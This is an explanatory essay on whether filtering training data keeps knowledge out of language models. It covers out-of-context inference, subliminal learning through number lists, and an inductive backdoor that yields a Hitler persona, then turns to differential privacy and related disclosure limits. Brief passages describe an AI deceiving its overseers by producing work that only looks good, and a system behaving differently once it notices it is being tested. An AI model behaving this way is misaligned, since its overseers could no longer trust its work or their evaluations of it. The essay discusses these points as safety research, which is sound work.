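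The topic filter that O'Brien and colleagues describe in *Deep Ignorance* works in two stages. Software first searches every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and keeps those with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total. A classifier, which is a smaller model trained on labelled examples, then estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain the unwanted material, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unwanted text but also removes more harmless text. Both stages judge each document separately, so the filter cannot detect information that two documents reveal only in combination, as the two sheets of a one-time pad do.

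### A city identified by its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model can work out a fact that none of its training examples states. The researchers gave code names to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Paris, for instance, became City 50337. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model long since replaced, by training it further on a small set of 25,225 new examples, about 5,000 for each city. Nearly all of these gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one, such as that City 50337 is 11,800 kilometres from Santiago or that it lies north of Kinshasa. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded ones, so that the model couldn't simply learn the name of a nearby city. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance.

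A single distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Santiago. A second distance gives another circle, which crosses the first in at most two places, and a third distance usually rules out one of them. Random errors make the location less precise, but they largely cancel out over hundreds of distances. The linking facts are the positions of Santiago, Kinshasa and the other known cities, which GPT-3.5 had learned in its original training.

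The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models which city each code stood for, without showing them any of the examples or letting them reason in writing first. On average the models named the right city 56% of the time. They also gave the right local food a probability of 57% when the four wrong options came from neighbouring countries, compared with 20% for blind guessing.

A model might say "Paris" to any question about an unnamed city, so the researchers also measured how often the models gave each answer when asked about a randomly chosen code. A model that knew which five cities were involved, but not which code belonged to which, would score about 20% on this baseline. The fine-tuned models consistently beat the baselines, and GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the same questions.

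When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the examples included distances to nearby places in Turkey. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Apparently it was biased toward famous cities, and the distances weren't enough to overcome this. The researchers chose five famous cities for that reason, so 56% is a favourable figure. They also gave the models a standing instruction that the codes stood for real cities, which is a large hint.

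Another of their tasks resembles the one-time pad. Several hidden variables were each 0 or 1, and each training example gave only the remainder when the sum of some of them was divided by 2. If the values are like coin tosses, the remainder for three variables gives no information about any one of them. After fine-tuning on thousands of these examples, GPT-3.5 assigned the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

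The models did worse when the hidden pattern was more complicated. For instance, when the examples came from a mixture of two arithmetic rules, GPT-3.5 beat the baseline but still performed poorly. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences about anything complex enough to be dangerous.

### Later tests

GPT-4o, a later model, gave mixed results in a related test. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned it on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl favours words that begin with a vowel. The descriptions included no sample replies. The researchers then showed the model sample replies as if it had written them, and asked for its name. After replies in German, it said "Pangolin" more often than either other name,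 and more often than it had without samples. It did badly with the other two chatbots, and seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to say "Axolotl". A smaller version of GPT-4o did poorly with all three names.

Letting a model reason in writing makes a large difference to whether it can combine facts it learned separately. For *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned models on pairs of invented facts. One document might name a woman's husband, and another the town where he was born. The models could work out where the woman's husband was born if they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance if they had to answer at once, although they had learned both facts. A later version of the paper reports that they could answer at once when one of the two facts was a real one from their original training.

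This fits the city experiment, in which the models combined newly learned distances with geography they already knew. It also suggests that tests without written reasoning underestimate what current models can do with scattered facts, because current models often write at length before they answer.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers written to match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each answer was harmless, and none identified him by itself. After fine-tuning, the model took on the persona of Hitler and gave harmful answers on other subjects too.

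Fifteen such answers can be enough to identify one person. If each answer fits one person in five, and the answers are independent, all fifteen together fit about one person in 30 billion. The model could connect the answers to Hitler because its original training data included text about him. A filter that checked each answer separately for dangerous or hateful content would have passed all 90.

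### Traits carried by numbers

Unlike the clues in these experiments, those that Cloud and colleagues described in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025) would not make sense to a human reader. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. Then they fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl much more often than before.

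The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different starting models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that a small enough step of training on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever that output is about. The proof applies to an idealised case in which both start with the same parameters and the teacher has changed only slightly.

The shared starting model serves as background knowledge here. The numbers are like a message in cipher, with the starting parameters as the key. To a person, or to a model with other parameters, they are only numbers. They contain nothing that a topic filter would remove, and the filter that Cloud and colleagues used was about as strict as a content filter can be.

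Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, dispute how general the effect is. LoRA reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. A setting called the rank determines how much the add-on can express. The researchers trained students on 10,000 number lists at a range of ranks, mainly using the model Qwen2.5-7B. Before fine-tuning, its answers mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, this rose to about 21% at rank 8 and 50% at rank 32, but was only about 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of an add-on. They never found it for dolphins, or at all in another model, Llama 3.1.

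The effect also depended on the standing instruction at the top of the conversation. A student fine-tuned and tested with Qwen's default instruction, which gives the model's name and maker, reached 50% for wolves. With an instruction that called it ChatGPT, it never went above 20%. Nief and colleagues traced most of the effect to the add-on's calculations at the word "Qwen". The student had apparently learned to favour wolves when that word was present.

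These results make the effect look fragile in the models tested, but calling it an "artifact" in general may be too strong. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison there. Cloud and colleagues also found a version of the effect in a small handwritten-digit recognition network trained without LoRA.

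Neither side has shown that ordinary web text carries traits in this way. The risk arises when a developer trains a model on the output of another model with the same starting point, and text written by people does not meet that condition.

### What filters have kept out

The best evidence that removing a topic works comes from models trained from scratch on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several such models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each. Their strongest filter removed every document flagged by a word list, without using a classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. Much of that loss was unnecessary. *Beyond Data Filtering*, by Shilov and colleagues, puts the precision of their biology filter at 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was off topic.

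O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this set, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model never saw the options side by side, and the researchers checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.

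The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version. They scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, although suppressing the knowledge after training lowered the score even more. O'Brien and colleagues found no drop in scores on tests of common sense, reading and subjects such as law and history.

Someone with a copy of a model can try to tamper with it by training it further to restore missing knowledge. This took far more effort with models trained on filtered data than with models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. Someone with enough suitable data and computing power can still teach the subject to any filtered model.

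Filtering removed facts from the models, but they could still understand and use those facts when somebody supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. A filtered model with a search engine could therefore find some of the information it lacks, although, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, its user could also search without the model.

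They also added documents with deliberately false biology to the training data, hoping to mislead the models. These documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with biology vocabulary to guess better on the test. If so, a document can help a reader with a topic even if what it says about that topic is wrong.

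### Removing words instead of documents

The early language model GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. A filter that removes whole documents leaves such passages in, so in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their most effective method was to replace every medical token with a blank marker and never train the model to predict that marker.

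They measured the damage by how much compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. Matching their largest models took an unfiltered model only about 1/7,000 of the compute when they had filtered out tokens, and about 1/30 when they had filtered out documents. The compute for a well-proportioned training run grows roughly with the square of the model's size. In medicine, document filtering therefore reduced a model with 1.8 billion parameters to the level of an unfiltered one with about 330 million, and token filtering reduced it to the level of one with about 21 million. That is smaller than any model in their range, so the 7,000 figure seems to be extrapolated from a trend line.

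Their other tests don't depend on that line. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. On common health questions, a judging model rated the token-filtered models' answers at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer incorrectly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores in other sciences and in the humanities stayed about the same, but token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, which is hard to separate from medicine.

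The filtered models could still recognise medical questions. When Rathi and Radford trained them to decline such questions, the models with blanked-out tokens did so about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and they still answered ordinary requests. They were worse at telling texts on neurology from texts on infectious disease. Recognising that a question is medical seems to take much less knowledge than answering it, perhaps because unfamiliar words are a clue.

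Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where articles on biology make up 3.7% of the text. When they removed only those articles, the model predicted biology better than when they also removed the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The experiment doesn't show whether the model inferred biology from these related subjects or read it there directly, because each article had a single label and an article on a disease may also describe how cells divide.

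Missing a few documents can make a filter much less effective. Shilov and colleagues also trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish while trying to keep them from learning Spanish. When the filter missed a small share of the Spanish stories, the models became much better at Spanish. A different method worked better. It steers what the model learns from labelled text into a reserved part of the network, then deletes that part after training. Some of what the model learned from unlabelled Spanish ended up there too, so the method doesn't depend on finding every document, but it makes training less efficient.

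### Why the results differ

The experiments on inference and those on filtering removed different amounts of background knowledge. GPT-3.5 lacked one fact about City 50337 but kept the rest of its knowledge of geography. The medical filter removed the field of medicine, including most of the facts that could link the remaining text to it. A comparable city experiment would train a model on data without any geography and then give it the distances. The model would learn that City 50337 is 11,800 kilometres from Santiago, but it would have no more background knowledge of Santiago than of City 50337.

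A filter that removes only one dangerous fact is much weaker than one that removes the fact's whole field. Removing too much may even have helped O'Brien and colleagues, because some of the harmless documents their word list flagged would have contained facts that link to the dangerous ones.

The amount of missing information also differed. Picking one city out of 500 takes about 9 bits, and there were about 5,000 examples for each answer. Medicine consists of a great many separate facts, many of which don't follow from anything else. For example, somebody had to give a drug to patients to find out that it causes a rash. If the remaining text carries no information about that outcome, then by the data processing inequality no model can extract it, however large. But some medical facts can be worked out. A model that knows chemistry and arithmetic could calculate the concentration of a solution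 without having read a medical text.

Nearly every training example in the city experiment was a clue, whereas clues in ordinary training data are scattered among billions of irrelevant sentences. Treutlein and colleagues thought this could make inference harder, but that the variety of ordinary data might make it easier. Their experiments don't show which effect is larger.

The results could also differ for larger models. The filtered models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and the leading models are far more capable. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, in the sense that filtered models improved in medicine more slowly than unfiltered ones. They warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a handful that a user supplies. They also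 point out that such a model would probably have to do much of its reasoning about the missing subject in writing, where a monitoring program could detect it.

Rathi and Radford's filter removes tokens that are about medicine, rather than tokens that improve a model's medical ability. They accept that some influential text may pass the filter because it contains no medical knowledge itself. Such text evidently didn't help much at the model sizes they tested. A larger model might get more out of it, since usable information depends on the reader, but these results don't show how much more.

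Filtering training data removes detailed knowledge more reliably than it removes dispositions. Researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because being rude or complying with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do either from many kinds of text. The details of a laboratory technique, by contrast, come from a small number of documents, so a model trained without those documents does not learn them.

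This is a hypothesis, but the other experiments fit it. A model that already has information about owls and Hitler needs very little more to express a love of owls or speak as Hitler. The fine-tuning data only had to select a role the model could already play, and number lists or answers expressing a taste for Wagner were enough. It would be much more surprising if number lists taught a model a procedure it had no information about, such as how to remove an appendix.

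### Keeping a system ignorant of people

Several researchers have proposed removing a much larger topic, human beings. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that AI systems without models of people have advantages. Developers check a system partly by whether they approve of its output. A system that can predict what they will approve of may produce work that only looks good, so their approval becomes weaker evidence that the work is good. A system that knows nothing about people would have no basis for that kind of deception.

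Kumar and Garrabrant weren't sure that a system could do enough useful work without modelling people. They also worried that it might acquire a model of people implicitly, even if nobody had built one in.

Evan Hubinger calls his version STEM AI in *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a system only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Because choosing the data by topic might not be enough, they would also use tools to inspect the system's internal workings and check that it wasn't thinking about anything else. Hubinger's main doubt was whether this approach would be competitive. Much of the work that companies would pay for, such as running a business or assisting a customer, requires an understanding of people, so a developer who limited a system this way might lose out to competitors.

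Engineering data also contains a lot of evidence about people. The height of a stair suggests how long their legs are, and a keyboard suggests how many fingers they have. These facts about bodies wouldn't help a system mislead anyone, but a manual on locks implies that some people steal, and the rules for resetting passwords imply that people forget things and that others impersonate them. Removing every such document would take out much of engineering. No one knows whether a system could develop a useful theory of its overseers from these hints. The filtering experiments suggest that it would be hard for a small model, because psychology, like medicine, has many details that don't follow from anything else.

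Users also give a STEM system information about people that its training data left out. Every question they type is a sample of human writing, and the questions would also show what people want and what they have failed to work out for themselves. This is a problem because O'Brien and colleagues' models made good use of information missing from their training data when it was included in the prompt.

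In *Censoring out-of-domain representations* (2017), Patrick LaVictoire tentatively proposed controlling a network's internal representations instead of its data. A second network would be trained to extract facts about a forbidden subject, such as human psychology, from the first network's internal activity. The first network would be trained to do its task well while making the second one fail. In principle, this could catch knowledge that the first network had inferred from permitted data, which a topic filter can't do.

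When a network is trained to hide information from a second network, the second network's failure may show only that it couldn't recover the information. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg trained networks to process social media posts while hiding the writer's race, gender or age from an opposing network. By the end of training, the opposing network did little better than guessing, but a new network trained on the same internal activity could still recover the hidden attributes well above chance.

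## Containment conditions that do not rely on topic

A containment condition is a requirement that a data release or a set of training data must meet to count as safe. Unlike topic filters, the conditions that statisticians and computer scientists have proposed do not depend on subject matter. Some limit what readers can learn, and others limit how much the published data can depend on the secret. Most come from work on databases about people. For example, a hospital might publish how many patients it admitted with each illness every week, but want to keep each patient's illness secret.

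### Dalenius's goal

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius gave a broad definition of disclosure, which *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) quotes. A disclosure happens whenever published statistics let someone determine a fact about a person more accurately than they could without the statistics, even if that person took no part in the survey or the reader also needed other information. Preventing all such disclosures would be a very strong protection, because readers could learn nothing about a person from a published database that they couldn't learn without it.

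Suppose the hospital reports that 30 of last week's 40 patients had flu. Ana's neighbour saw an ambulance take her there and thought there was a 20% chance that she had flu. The neighbour should now raise that estimate to about 75%. The hospital has published nothing about Ana in particular, but by Dalenius's definition it has made a disclosure about her.

Dalenius wrote that eliminating disclosure was "not operationally feasible". He also advised an American government group that adopted his definition. In the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978), the group observed that almost any table about a population reduces uncertainty about its members. It warned agencies against trying to remove all risk, because they would have to stop publishing most or all of their statistics.

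### Why a useful release cannot meet it

In *Differential Privacy* (2006), the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork turned this practical worry into a proof, which she had worked out with Moni Naor. Her example supposes that the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is a secret. A database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities, and a reader happens to know that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little by itself, but if the database gives the average as 65 inches, the reader can work out that Gross is 63 inches tall. Removing her from the database wouldn't help, because the reader could work out her height even if she had never been in it.

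Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, show that the same thing can happen with any useful release and almost any secret. Their proof uses whatever readers learn from the release as the key to a one-time pad. For the hospital, it works like this:

1. A release is useful only if it contains something that readers couldn't already predict. Suppose they have no idea whether this week's flu count will be odd or even.
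2. Somebody who has seen the hospital's records knows the flu count and also knows whether Ana has hepatitis.
3. This person tells a reader either "The flu count is odd if and only if Ana has hepatitis" or "The flu count is even if and only if Ana has hepatitis", whichever is true.
4. The statement alone is useless to the reader, because odd and even are equally likely whether or not Ana has hepatitis.
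5. When the hospital publishes the count, the reader finds out.

Real statistics are more predictable than coin tosses, and most secrets are longer than one yes or no. Dwork and Naor therefore use a randomness extractor, which turns a long, partly predictable string of data into a shorter, almost perfectly random one. Adding random errors to the counts doesn't protect the hospital either. The insider wouldn't know exactly which numbers the reader will see, but a "fuzzy" extractor produces the same key from any two versions that are close enough. Counts accurate enough to be useful are accurate enough to produce the key. The procedure also takes very little computing power.

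The proof doesn't apply to a hospital that publishes nothing, or only random digits. Dwork and Naor conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Encryption avoids this obstacle because only the intended recipient has the key, so a message can be useful to them without being useful to an eavesdropper. Anyone can read a public table, so the hospital can't inform researchers without also informing people who are curious about Ana.

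Dwork and Naor call the adversary in their proof "arguably contrived", and it is, because an insider who knows that Ana has hepatitis and wants to reveal it could say so directly. The adversary's linking fact is the rigged kind, which only someone who knows the secret can supply.

But Dalenius's goal also fails with ordinary background knowledge. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, imagine a health insurer that doesn't know smoking is connected with lung disease. When a study establishes the connection, the insurer raises premiums for all smokers, including Alice, who wasn't in the study. The linking fact is that Alice smokes, which the insurer can find out without knowing anything about her lungs. To protect Alice in Dalenius's sense, the researchers would have had to withhold their discovery.

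### Differential privacy

Since the study harms Alice whether or not she takes part, Dwork and her colleague Frank McSherry asked a different question: how much extra risk does a person take by being in the database? Their answer was differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the published result. A procedure K for producing results is ε-differentially private if

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

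for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results. The number e is about 2.718, and the probabilities come from randomness in the procedure itself. Since either database can be D₁, the inequality limits changes in both directions.

A smaller epsilon (ε) gives more protection because it sets a tighter limit on how much changing one record can affect the probability of any result. If epsilon is 0, the change can't affect the probability at all. If it is 0.1, the change can multiply or divide the probability by at most 1.105, and if it is 1, by at most 2.72.

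Exact counts fail this condition for every epsilon. Suppose the hospital has 42 hepatitis patients, including Ana. The probability that it publishes "42" is 1 with her record and 0 without it, and no multiple of 0 equals 1. In practice, someone who knows about the other 41 patients can subtract them from the count. *Frequency tables*, a guide to publishing such data, warns that subtraction can in effect reduce a large count to a single person.

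Dwork's solution is to add random noise to the count. With epsilon at 0.1, an error of 3 patients is 1.105 times as likely as an error of 4, an error of 4 is 1.105 times as likely as an error of 5, and so on in both directions. Suppose the hospital publishes 45. The error is 3 if Ana is one of the 42 patients, and 4 if she isn't and the true count is 41. The published number is therefore at most 1.105 times as likely in one case as in the other.

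The average error is 1/ε, or 10 patients in this example. That hardly matters in a count of 50,000 flu patients, but it makes a count of three patients with a rare disease useless. Publishing a whole table of illnesses doesn't require more noise in each count, as long as each patient appears under only one illness, because adding or removing a patient then changes only one count.

### Randomized response

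The hospital has to know the true count before it can add noise. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner described a method for surveying people who don't trust the interviewer. In one version, the hospital asks patients whether they use illegal drugs, and each patient tosses a coin in private before answering. Patients who get heads answer truthfully, while those who get tails toss again and say "yes" for heads or "no" for tails.

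Half the patients tell the truth because of the first toss, and another quarter give the true answer by chance. A drug user therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, and anyone else does so with probability 1/4. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is 3:1, so epsilon is ln 3, or about 1.1.

Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 10% chance that Ben uses drugs, and then hears him say "yes". Of a thousand patients like Ben, 100 would be users, and 75 of them would say "yes". Of the 900 others, 225 would also say "yes". So 75 of the 300 patients who say "yes" would be users, and the nurse should raise the probability to 25%. A "no" would lower it from 10% to about 3.6%. However much else the nurse knows about Ben, his answer can't move her from 10% to more than 25% unless she knows how his coins landed.

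The hospital can still estimate how many of its patients use drugs. If none of the thousand did, about 250 would say "yes", and each user adds half a "yes" on average. A total of 300 therefore suggests about 100 users, with a typical error of about 27. The estimate would be much more accurate if patients could trust the hospital with their true answers. The hospital could then add noise only to the total and achieve the same epsilon with an average error of less than one patient.

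Asking again weakens the protection. If Ben answers the question three times with new coin tosses and says "yes" each time, the likelihood ratio is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27:1, and the nurse's estimate should rise from 10% to 75%. In general, the epsilons of successive releases add up. If the hospital admits a patient every week for a year, the patient appears in 52 tables, and an epsilon of 0.1 for each table gives a total of 5.2, which allows a likelihood ratio of about 180:1. The hospital therefore needs to set one limit for all its releases, and add more noise or stop publishing when it reaches that limit.

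### What "any background knowledge" means

People often say that differential privacy works whatever readers already know. Kasiviswanathan and Smith make this precise. They claim that a reader who sees the result the hospital computed from its real records would draw nearly the same conclusions if the hospital had replaced Ana's record with a blank before computing it.

The reader may start with any beliefs about the patients, including beliefs about how their illnesses are connected. To update those beliefs, the reader takes each possible set of records, multiplies its probability by the chance that it would have produced the published result, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Blanking Ana's record changes each of those chances by a factor of at most e^ε, and the rescaling can change the result by another factor of up to e^ε. So blanking her record changes each final probability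 by a factor of at most e^(2ε), which is about 1.22 when ε is 0.1. This limit holds however much computing power the reader has.

The definition limits the ratio between probabilities because a limit on their difference could still allow serious leaks. Suppose the hospital picks one of its thousand patients at random and publishes that patient's whole file. Including any one patient's file changes the probability of any result by at most 1 in 1,000, but somebody is always exposed. Differential privacy rules this out because Ana's file would be published with probability 1/1,000 if it is in the database and 0 if it isn't, so the ratio is unbounded.

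A common relaxation adds a small number, delta (δ), to the right-hand side of the inequality, so that a procedure can occasionally break the ratio limit. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) shows that a version of the guarantee about background knowledge still holds after this change. But delta has to be tiny, or the condition again allows publishing a random patient's file. Kasiviswanathan and Smith recommend keeping it below about ε² divided by the number of people. For a thousand patients and an epsilon of 0.1, that is 1 in 100,000.

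### Facts about a population

Differential privacy would allow the study that raised Alice's insurance premium. Tschantz and colleagues give a more troubling example, a neural network that researchers trained to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. If the researchers had used differential privacy in training, each participant's photograph would have made little difference to the result. Anyone could still use the network on a photograph of a participant, or of someone who had refused to take part. To prevent this, a person would need to persuade many others to refuse as well.

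McSherry defends this limit by distinguishing secrets "from you", which you hand over as data, from secrets "about you", which others can work out without your data. He suggests that people may have a right to privacy only for data they own, since preventing every inference about them would also prevent scientific progress.

That is a reasonable view of medical research, but it makes differential privacy unsuitable for protecting a secret that many records share. Suppose the hospital wants to hide an outbreak of 500 infections. Adding noise of about ten patients would protect each infected person's record but leave the outbreak obvious. This is by design, because the method is meant to let readers learn about groups. Dwork extends the guarantee to groups by multiplying epsilon by the number of people. With an epsilon of 0.1, the limit for these 500 patients is a factor of e⁵⁰, which is effectively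 no protection.

### Records that depend on each other

In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala objected that even an individual's secret can leak if other people's records depend on it. Suppose a ward contains only Ana's family of ten, and an infection spreads so easily that either all ten have it or none do. The hospital publishes the number of infections with epsilon set to 1, so the average error is one patient. If it publishes a number close to 10, readers can be almost certain that Ana is infected. The likelihood ratio can reach e¹⁰ (about 22,000), even though the limit for a single record is e¹ (about 2.72).

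Some researchers concluded that differential privacy assumes people's records are independent. Others thought it assumes a reader who already knows every record except one. In Ana's case, that reader learns nothing from the count, because someone who knows that the other nine family members are infected already knows about Ana. Someone who knows nothing about the family learns the most. Protecting a secret from the best-informed reader therefore doesn't guarantee protecting it from everyone else.

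Tschantz and colleagues resolve much of this dispute by separating causes from associations. In their example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect both her record and Byron's, so the genes' combined effect on the result can be up to twice epsilon. Changing only the entry in Ada's record would leave Byron's the same and have an effect of at most epsilon. Differential privacy limits the effect of the entry however the records are related, but it limits what readers learn about Ada's health only under an additional assumption, such as independent records.

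A stronger statement is possible when the records are independent. Kasiviswanathan and Smith describe a result by Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou about statistical tests for a fact in someone's record. If epsilon is 0.1, a test that reports hepatitis 5% of the time when the person doesn't have it can report it at most about 5.5% of the time when they do. A test could do much better in Ana's family, where the records are far from independent.

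Kifer and Machanavajjhala's objection doesn't show that the definition is faulty, because even if the hospital had blanked Ana's record, it would have published a number close to 9 and readers would have reached the same conclusion about her. But the definition doesn't help Ana if she wanted to keep her infection secret.

### Noninterference and measures of leakage

Noninterference, an older condition from computer security, allows no effect at all. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed it in 1982 for computers shared by people with and without access to secrets. Nothing that the people with access do may change what the others see. Applied to data, this means the output must not vary with the secret. Tschantz and colleagues point out that differential privacy with an epsilon of 0 is the same condition.

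If the hospital requires that changing any one patient's record never affect what it publishes, it can't publish any counts. We can turn any set of records into any other by changing one record at a time, so if no single change may affect the output, the output has to be the same for every set. The hospital could publish its address and visiting hours, but nothing it had learned from its patients.

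A program can satisfy noninterference for a secret and still let readers infer it. In the fishing port, a program that reads only the weather records produces the same output whatever the price records contain, so it satisfies noninterference for the price records. But a buyer can use its storm reports to predict the price of fish. Like differential privacy, noninterference limits how a particular input affects the output, not what readers can conclude from other facts.

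Many ordinary systems can't satisfy the condition. A cash machine has to respond differently to a correct and an incorrect PIN, so its response varies with the secret. When it rejects a guess, a thief learns that the four-digit PIN is one of the other 9,999. Nobody would call the machine insecure for that alone, provided it keeps the card after a few failed attempts. Researchers therefore began to measure how much a system leaks instead of requiring that it leak nothing.

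Mutual information is an obvious measure. If all PINs are equally likely, one guess at the machine reveals about 0.0015 bits on average. But Geoffrey Smith argued in 2009 that such averages can be misleading. Consider two programs that handle a random secret of 64 binary digits:

- One always prints the last nine digits, which leaks 9 bits.
- The other prints the whole secret if it ends in three zeros, and otherwise prints the number 1. This leaks about 8.2 bits on average.

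The program that prints nine digits leaks more by this measure, but a thief would still have only about a one in 36 million billion chance of guessing the other 55. The other program reveals the entire secret one time in eight. Smith proposed measuring how much a program improves a thief's chance of guessing the secret in one try. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the program that prints nine digits leaks 9 bits and the other leaks 61.

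The measures also give different results for the cash machine. A thief who first tries one PIN there doubles the chance of then naming the right one, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, so Smith's measure gives 1 bit instead of 0.0015. Which number matters depends on what the thief can do with a correct guess and how many tries are allowed.

Leakage measures require a probability for each possible secret, and those probabilities depend on what the reader knows. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (2016) restates the relaxed form of differential privacy as a limit, in bits, on what a result reveals to a reader who already knows every other record. According to Tschantz and colleagues, McSherry considers the connection rather weak. The hospital should also distinguish leaks about one patient from leaks about its records as a whole. Gilles Barthe and Boris Köpf found that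 their limit on what a differentially private result can reveal about an entire database rises as the database grows. Readers can therefore learn more in total from a larger hospital, even if they learn little about each patient's record.

### Naming the reader's background

The hospital could also write down what it expects readers to know, and check that readers with that knowledge can't use its counts to discover anyone's illness. European courts do something similar when they consider the means of identification that people are likely to use. In the lecture slides *Privacy of Correlated Data & Relaxations of Differential Privacy*, Machanavajjhala (2012) argues that nobody can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assuming something about the data and the reader's background. He uses "privacy" in the stronger sense of limiting what readers learn.

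In Kifer and Machanavajjhala's Pufferfish framework, whoever publishes the data makes the assumptions explicit by listing the secrets to protect and the ways readers might think the data arose. For Ana's family, the hospital could include the possibility that all ten have the same infection, and would then need to add much more noise. If it could safely assume that patients' illnesses are unrelated, it could add less.

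The assumptions can fail in ways that are hard to notice. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* discusses a definition that counts a release as private if someone without Ana's record could have simulated it. But if the database contains an exact copy of every record, the simulator can reconstruct Ana's record from its copy, so publishing the entire database counts as private.

More often, a reader obtains a fact that isn't on the list. Suppose Ana has one illness and has visited two hospitals. One publishes a table from which her neighbour can work out that she has flu, asthma or hepatitis. The other's table narrows it down to hepatitis, diabetes or an ulcer. The neighbour can combine the two and conclude that she has hepatitis. Each hospital correctly judged that its own table left three possibilities, but assumed that readers wouldn't have the other hospital's table.

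A list of facts also leaves out what readers can do with them. The hospital might correctly predict that its readers will have the voter roll, but not that somebody will write a program to match it with other records. Reviewing the list regularly would help with future tables, but the hospital can't take back a table that people have already copied.

### Testing what a reader can do

The hospital could hire people to try to discover patients' illnesses, instead of predicting what readers can work out. These testers would use the counts and anything else they could find, and the hospital would publish the counts only if the testers failed to discover any patient's illness. Developers of language models use the same kind of condition when they filter the training data and then test whether the model has the unwanted ability.

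A successful attack proves that the release is unsafe for at least some readers, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that it is safe. Suppose the hospital hires 20 testers, and 1% of people with their training could find Ana's illness. There is an 82% chance that all 20 will fail. If 10,000 equally capable people then read the published table, about 100 of them should be able to find it. Hiring more testers makes it more likely that at least one will succeed, but it doesn't help if the dangerous reader has a skill or a fact that no tester had.

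Even the same reader may do better later, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did once the prompt included the missing material. Testing such a model without that material would give a correct result for the model alone but underestimate what it could do for a user who had the right document. The tester therefore has to include the tools and documents the reader is likely to get, and repeat the test when those change.

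Realistic tests can also be hard to build. The essay *Entanglement* argues that testing an AI system on an important task requires giving it a lot of information about its surroundings, much of which the testers might have to invent. The system may notice inconsistencies in the invented information, because they are easier to find than to avoid. If it realises it is being tested, it may not behave as it would elsewhere.

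### The minimum a useful task requires

All these conditions would be easier to meet if people could get useful work done without revealing any information. *Entanglement* conjectures that this is usually impossible, because each task requires some minimum of information about its setting. For example, a robot that plays chess on your behalf may see the whole room. You could instead type your opponent's moves into a program, or give it only the current position. You could also rotate or mirror the position where this makes no difference to the game. But you can't remove every detail, because the program needs some information about the position to suggest a good move.

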